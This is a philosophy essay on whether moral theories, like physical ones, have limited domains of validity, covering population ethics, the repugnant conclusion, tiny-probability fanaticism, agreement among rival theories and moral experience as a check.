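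A consequentialist can reply that the proposal is about guides and not standards. The proposal then requires only that rules give nearly the best results for people with limited foresight, and a deontologist can accept that while still holding that promises bind for other reasons. This reply works, but the proposal then shows only that deontological rules are useful to consequentialists, and leaves open whether deontology is an approximation to consequentialism.

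Critics can also object that calling consequentialism the deeper theory assumes what is in dispute. Physicists accepted relativity as deeper than Newton's theory because it accounted for Mercury's orbit, which both sides could observe. Consequentialism has no comparable success that deontologists accept. Deontologists can even reverse the relation, which isn't possible with Newton's theory and relativity. When every option respects everyone's rights, a Kantian may think it best to do whatever helps people most, as the paramedic does. Consequentialism would then be an effective theory of deontology, valid where nobody's rights are at stake.

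The best response is to keep the idea that moral principles have limited domains, but stop ranking the theories by depth. On Baron and colleagues' account of effective laws, scientists can identify a law's domain from evidence, without a successor theory. Moral philosophers could similarly look for kinds of cases in which a principle fits careful judgement and the rival theories agree. Keeping an ordinary promise to a friend is probably one such case, whichever theory turns out to be deeper. But the clockmaker's error estimate came from a fuller equation for the pendulum. Without an agreed deeper theory, nobody can calculate how quickly a moral principle goes wrong outside the cases where the theories agree.

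## How could we recognize where a moral theory stops working?

Rival moral theories agree about many ordinary promises, but this agreement doesn't show how unusual a case can be before a theory gives the wrong answer. Engineers can judge where a physical theory stops working by using a domain parameter, an error estimate, a breakdown signal and an independent check. Ethics may have a counterpart to each. These counterparts are easiest to examine in theories that use numbers, such as total utilitarianism, in which a population's value is the sum of everyone's welfare.

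### Looking for a domain parameter

The number of people a decision affects is a poor sign of where a moral theory stops working, even though it is easy to count and many of the strangest results in ethics involve enormous populations. A decision can affect billions of people and still be simple. For example, giving them all a cheap and harmless vaccine that would spare each of them a week of illness is right according to every familiar moral theory.

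It often matters more whether a decision changes how many people exist. The table compares total utilitarianism with two rivals. Average utilitarianism ranks populations by their average welfare. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed level, here 10, from each person's welfare and adds up the results. The starting population is 10 billion people, each with a welfare of 80.

| Change | Total | Average | Critical level of 10 |
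|---|---|---|---|
| Raise everyone's welfare to 81 | Better | Better | Better |
| Add a billion people at 50 | Better | Worse | Better |
| Add a billion people at 5 | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Replace everyone with 100 trillion people at 0.01 | Better | Worse | Worse |

If the number of people stays the same, the three theories always agree, however large the population is. The change in population size is therefore a good domain parameter for agreement among them. It isn't a good one for agreement with deontology, which can conflict with all three over whether to kill one person to save five.

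The size of the stakes is harder to use, because people need a theory of value to measure it. A utilitarian and a deontologist may disagree about how much is at stake when someone breaks a promise. High stakes also don't necessarily make a choice difficult, since saving two billion lives is clearly better than saving one billion.

Probability has a well-established scale, so a moral theory might stop working below some very small probability. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why that boundary is hard to locate. In their example, you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten times as many years but is 0.1% less likely to work, and then keeps repeating the offer.

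| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 2 in 10²² |

Each trade looks worth making, but after 50,000 of them you will almost certainly die that night. No single trade stands out as the mistake, and Beckstead and Thomas point out that no natural threshold separates high probabilities from low ones.

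A rule that ignored outcomes below some probability would also depend on how finely people describe the outcomes. An even chance of ten happy years is well above any sensible threshold. But those years could go in countless slightly different ways, and each exact version might fall below the threshold and be ignored.

The remaining candidate, distance from the cases on which people formed their moral judgements, is probably the most relevant of the four and the hardest to measure. For numbers of people, we have a rough scale. Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, suggests that most of us have a fairly decent grasp of numbers under 1,000, so a choice about 80 trillion people is far outside the familiar range. But a case can involve one person and still be unfamiliar, as with the first patients on ventilators. To measure distance in general, we would have to know which differences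 between cases matter morally, and the theories often disagree about that.

### An exact boundary between two theories

Physicists often estimate a theory's error by comparing it with a fuller theory. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2022) make a similar comparison between theories of population. They consider the "background population", meaning everyone a choice doesn't affect, such as past generations, many animals and any distant aliens.

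In an example based on theirs, 10 billion people have a welfare of 1. We can raise them all to 2, or leave them as they are and create a trillion new people at 1.5. If nobody else exists, the first option gives an average of 2 and the second an average of about 1.5, so average utilitarianism favours the first. Total utilitarianism favours the second. Now add a background population of 5 billion whose average welfare is zero. The averages become 1.33 and 1.49, so both theories favour the second option.

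Tarsney and Thomas prove that average utilitarianism agrees with a critical-level theory whenever the background population is large enough and the critical level is the background's average welfare. When that average is zero, the critical-level theory is the same as total utilitarianism. Their formula for how large the background has to be gives about 3.4 billion in this example. They argue that the real background population is at least orders of magnitude larger than the present human population, so the theories may agree about many practical choices.

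This is the closest thing in ethics to the clockmaker's calculation, because it gives a measurable quantity and an exact boundary. But it shows only where one theory matches another. The clockmaker also compares two formulas, but people have tested the fuller pendulum equation on real pendulums, while total utilitarianism has had no comparable test.

### The repugnant conclusion

Ten billion people at a welfare of 80 have a total welfare of 800 billion. Eighty trillion people at a welfare of 0.01, whose lives are barely worth living, have the same total. Total utilitarianism therefore implies that any population of more than 80 trillion at 0.01 is better than the 10 billion flourishing people. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

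Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, describes a worse version, the very repugnant conclusion. Suppose the larger population also includes 10 billion people in agony, with a welfare of −80 each. Total utilitarianism still ranks that population higher if more than 160 trillion other people in it have a welfare of 0.01.

Many philosophers take such results to show that total utilitarianism has failed. The only warning, though, is that the answer seems unacceptable, and not everyone agrees that it is. The theory's arithmetic still works at 80 trillion people. In physics, by contrast, a theory can break down by predicting a probability above one, which is impossible whatever anyone thinks of it.

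The conclusion is also hard to avoid, because it doesn't depend on adding up welfare. *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* derives it from two conditions. The first is that a population is better than another of the same size if its members are equally well off and all better off than anyone in the other. The second is that, for any population at a given level of welfare, some larger population at a slightly lower level is at least as good.

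For example, someone might accept a 1% fall in welfare whenever the population grows by 2%. Starting from 10 billion people with a welfare level of 80, about 895 such steps lead to 500,000 trillion people with a welfare level just under 0.01. As with the devil's trades, it is hard to say which step was the mistake.

Arrhenius proves a stronger result from five conditions:

| Condition | Roughly what it requires |
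|---|---|
| Egalitarian dominance | Of two populations of the same size, one is better if its members are equally well off and all better off than anyone in the other. |
| Non-elitism | A slight loss for one of the best-off people can be worth it if it brings enough worse-off people up to the same level. |
| Non-extreme priority | A slight gain for one person matters less than giving enough other people excellent lives instead of lives barely worth living. |
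| Weak non-sadism | There is some amount of suffering that is never better to add than people with lives worth living. |
| Weak quality addition | Adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding a certain number of terrible lives and any number of lives barely worth living. |

No ranking of all possible populations satisfies all five conditions. Total utilitarianism violates the fifth, and any theory that satisfies the fifth must violate at least one of the other four. So a strange result alone can't show that a theory is worse than its rivals.

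The philosopher Simon Knutsson denies that every theory of population has counterintuitive implications, and holds that it is always wrong to try to increase happiness if doing so means more suffering. He attributes the disagreement mainly to differences in people's judgements and background ideas. If he is right, philosophers may disagree about whether a particular implication shows that a theory has stopped working.

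The theorem covers populations of every possible size, so it also does not rule out theories with limited domains. *Resolving the repugnant conclusion* argues that if the available comparisons are limited, whether the conclusion arises depends on the facts and not on logic alone. For example, if no more than 50 trillion people could ever exist, total utilitarianism would never rank people at a welfare level of 0.01 above 10 billion people at 80. But it would still rank 9 trillion people at 0.01 above a billion at 80, so a limit on numbers reduces the problem but does not remove it.

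### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Expected-value reasoning multiplies each outcome's value by its probability and adds the results. By this measure, a one in 10²⁰ chance of gaining 10³⁰ units of value is worth 10 billion units, so it is better than a certain gain of 1 billion units. Someone who took a billion such gambles would have only a one in 100 billion chance of winning even once.

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, gives a more concrete example. You can spend $2,000 on bednets that are certain to save one person from malaria, or on research that has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future, through computers made of an exotic form of matter. Wilkinson uses "fanaticism" for the view that, however small a probability is, a large enough gain at that probability is better than a modest gain for certain. Beckstead and Thomas call nearly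 the same view "recklessness".

They show that people who reject recklessness have to accept one of two other conclusions. The first is that some of the devil's trades are not improvements, even though they multiply the prize enormously for a tiny loss of probability. The second is that "better than" is not transitive, so A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

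The usual way to refuse a trade is to put an upper limit on value. But if many wonderful things happened long ago in remote galaxies, the universe may already be close to that limit, and greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would then add almost no value. Beckstead and Thomas find this hard to believe.

Expected-value reasoning does give one sign of breakdown that resembles those in physics. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize is 2 units if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. By this reasoning, the gamble is worth more than any possible prize, so a player who had just won would always do better to give back the prize and play again. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless theories in general conflict with very plausible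 principles in similar ways.

This signal doesn't depend on anyone's moral feelings, but it comes late, as the impossible probabilities did in Fermi's theory. A one in 10²⁰ chance of 10³⁰ units has an ordinary finite expected value. If expected-value reasoning is already wrong there, the arithmetic doesn't show it.

Averaging over several moral theories may not protect people who are unsure which one is right. Suppose someone is 99% confident that no outcome can be worth more than two billion units, and 1% confident that value has no limit. They must choose between a certain billion units and a one in 10²⁰ chance of a prize that the unlimited theory values at 10³³. The unlimited theory adds 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ × 10³³, or 100 billion, units to the gamble's average value, so averaging favors the gamble. Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who handles moral uncertainty in this way must be reckless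 if they give recklessness any credence.

### Should we doubt the theory or the intuition?

In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists agreed that a theory of population can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. They didn't endorse the conclusion, and their reasons for agreeing differed. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues list several reasons to distrust the intuition against the conclusion. People can't picture very large numbers and are bad at adding up many small amounts. They may imagine themselves as members of the populations, which favours the population with better lives. They may also mistake a life barely worth living for a bad one.

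The philosopher John Broome argues that nobody can intuitively grasp tens of billions of people. He recommends relying on theory instead, as engineers did when they began to bridge wide rivers with steel and concrete. But engineers could test their theory by loading a bridge to see whether it held, and there is no obvious way to test a moral theory like this.

Pummer defends intuition with a different example. Many people think that two years of torture is worse than any number of minute-long, mildly annoying pains from hangnails. Pummer argues that if a better grasp of large numbers would change their minds, their confidence should fall as the number of hangnail pains grows. Yet they are just as confident about 128 years of hangnail pain as about four years. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who ignored the number would also stay equally confident. In *Against Large Number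 Scepticism*, Mogensen (2022) considers the evidence that people respond less and less to each additional life lost or saved, but finds the case for distrusting these intuitions unconvincing.

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2024), in *Population ethical intuitions*, ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants on how ordinary people judge populations. In an online discussion, *The psychology of population ethics*, one of the researchers warned against basing policy on such reactions. People's answers were often inconsistent and depended on the question's framing, and they tended to change after more careful thought.

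Intuitions about small probabilities have also proved unreliable. Wilkinson cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a false-positive rate of one in 100 as when the rate was one in a million. People who misjudge a probability of 1% in this way are unlikely to judge a probability of 10⁻²⁰ well.

However, the same doubt weakens the argument for fanaticism. Most of the devil's trades involve tiny probabilities, and the main reason to think they are improvements is that they seem to be. Wilkinson accepts that some people will prefer to reject the trades, and gives other arguments that don't depend on the trades.

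Evolutionary debunking arguments raise a more general doubt about intuition. Natural selection favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) compares our values to a belief produced by a pill. If you learned that someone had given you a pill to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, the belief might still be true, but you would no longer have a good reason to hold it.

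If this argument succeeds against all moral beliefs, it undermines judgements about promises as much as judgements about trillions of people, so there is no region where we can trust our judgements. Narrower versions apply only to particular values, such as a desire for retribution or a preference for our own species. Dale and Saad distinguish arguments that our values are deeply mistaken from arguments that they are roughly right but depend on parochial categories. An AI system aligned with our values might cause a moral catastrophe in the first case, but its mistakes might be tolerable in the second.

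The doubts about intuition are strong enough that the repugnant conclusion doesn't refute total utilitarianism, but they don't support the theory either. People trust it largely because it fits their judgements about familiar cases, and a population of 80 trillion is far outside those cases. When intuition and theory conflict outside the range where either has been tested, at least one of them is wrong, but we can't tell which from the conflict alone.

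### Where rival theories agree

*The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Alexander, 2018) uses strength as an analogy to explain why moral theories might agree in ordinary cases and conflict in extreme ones. People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, so one word, "strong", is useful for both. But the person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip, so when we compare the strongest people, we have to decide which kind of strength we mean.

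Alexander thinks people learn moral concepts from examples in much the same way. Everyone learns that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad, and many rules fit these examples, including a utilitarian rule, a religious rule and a rule about rights. Philosophers tend to find a theory plausible because it fits such examples. The rules lead to different outcomes only when someone has the power to follow one of them to its limit. A utilitarian might then fill the universe with drugged rats, while a religious believer might want everyone to sing hymns forever.

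Alexander adds that moral theories diverge more severely than kinds of strength do. The person with the strongest arms still has a better grip than most people. But the religious believer would see a universe of drugged rats as an abomination rather than the second-best outcome.

Alexander's better comparison is with the trains of the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share the same track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so a passenger on that stretch can take any of them. Beyond that stretch, the red line goes to Richmond and the green line goes to Warm Springs, on the opposite side of the map. A passenger who had travelled only on the shared track could not tell which line they had been following.

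One reader of the essay concluded that people should do what several moral systems agree is good. Another replied that this is sensible for everyone now alive, because nobody has the power to remake the world, but harder to apply to a being that had that power. Zuber and colleagues similarly suggest that theories which imply the repugnant conclusion may agree in every feasible case with theories that avoid it. Which cases are feasible depends on what the actor can do, so an AI system that gained new abilities could face cases where the theories disagree, even if its values had not changed.

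Disagreement among moral theories is a useful warning, like disagreement among reward models. If total and average utilitarianism give opposite answers, at least one of them is wrong, and a cautious agent has reason to stop and ask.

Agreement among moral theories is weaker evidence, partly because the theories aren't independent. Philosophers discard theories that conflict too much with ordinary judgements, so the theories that remain agree about ordinary cases whether or not those judgements are right. In a society that accepted slavery, theories selected this way might all have permitted it. If people today are wrong to discount the suffering of animals, theories that count only human welfare will agree with one another and share the mistake.

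Theories can also agree on an answer that many people reject. Average utilitarianism avoids the repugnant conclusion when there is no background population. But if the background population is 100 trillion beings with an average welfare of zero, average and total utilitarianism both rank adding 500 trillion people with welfare 0.01 above adding 10 billion people with welfare 80. Someone who finds this conclusion repugnant will think both theories are wrong.

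People who think moral facts are independent of us also face this problem, because they still have to find out what is right and have only the same ordinary examples to learn from. Alexander, who thinks morality depends on our own conception of it, regards this as a problem only for people who share that view, arguing that the others can simply do what is actually right.

### Moral experience as an independent check

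Held (1983), in *The Validity of Moral Theories*, argues that moral experience can provide a check that doesn't depend on the moral theory being tested, much as observation does in science. Just as people can compare a scientific theory's predictions with what they observe, a person can do what a moral theory prescribes in a particular situation and judge whether the action was right.

For example, someone may believe that wrongdoers deserve harsh punishment, then watch a punishment and find that they can't approve of it. Someone else may think that helping strangers is much less important than not harming them, then be surprised by their own dismay when they see people starve because others wouldn't help. In both cases, the judgement conflicts with the person's theory, so the theory alone can't have produced it.

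Held requires us to test moral theories in real situations, because on this view a thought experiment only tests whether one part of a theory fits with another. By this standard, neither the repugnant conclusion nor the devil's trades can test a theory, since nobody has lived through either. We can therefore use moral experience to check theories in ordinary life, but not in the extreme cases where they disagree most.

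Held argues that sceptics make an unfair comparison when they object that people disagree far more about moral judgements than about measurements. They usually compare a simple observation, such as litmus paper turning blue, with a complex judgement about a particular abortion. Almost everyone agrees that it is better to be free of severe pain if nothing else changes. Scientific observations also depend on theory to some extent, and medical researchers learn from tests whose results can be disputed.

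These replies show that moral experience can provide some evidence, but that evidence is less independent of theory than a stopwatch reading, which is the same for people with opposite theories of the pendulum. A person's approval or dismay may come from the same upbringing that made a theory attractive to them. Held would let people set aside reactions that come from nausea, popular opinion or habitual distaste, but they have to decide for themselves which reactions those are. Moral experience is most convincing when it surprises people, as it did the supporter of harsh punishment.

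### How many of the four does ethics have?

Ethics doesn't fully meet any of the four requirements. It comes closest to having an independent check, because people can compare a principle with their experience of acting on it, at least in familiar situations whose results they live to see.

Moral theory partly meets the requirement for a domain parameter. Changes in population size and the size of the background population mark exact boundaries, but only between particular theories. Distance from familiar cases would apply to every theory, but there is no general scale for measuring it.

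Many signs can suggest that a moral theory has stopped working, but they are hard to interpret. An infinite expected value clearly indicates a problem, but it appears only in extreme gambles. The repugnant conclusion may mean that the theory has failed, that our intuition is wrong, or that no theory could satisfy all our intuitions about populations of unlimited size.

Ethics has no way to estimate a moral theory's error. Philosophers can calculate how far total utilitarianism differs from average utilitarianism in a given case, but not how far either differs from the truth.
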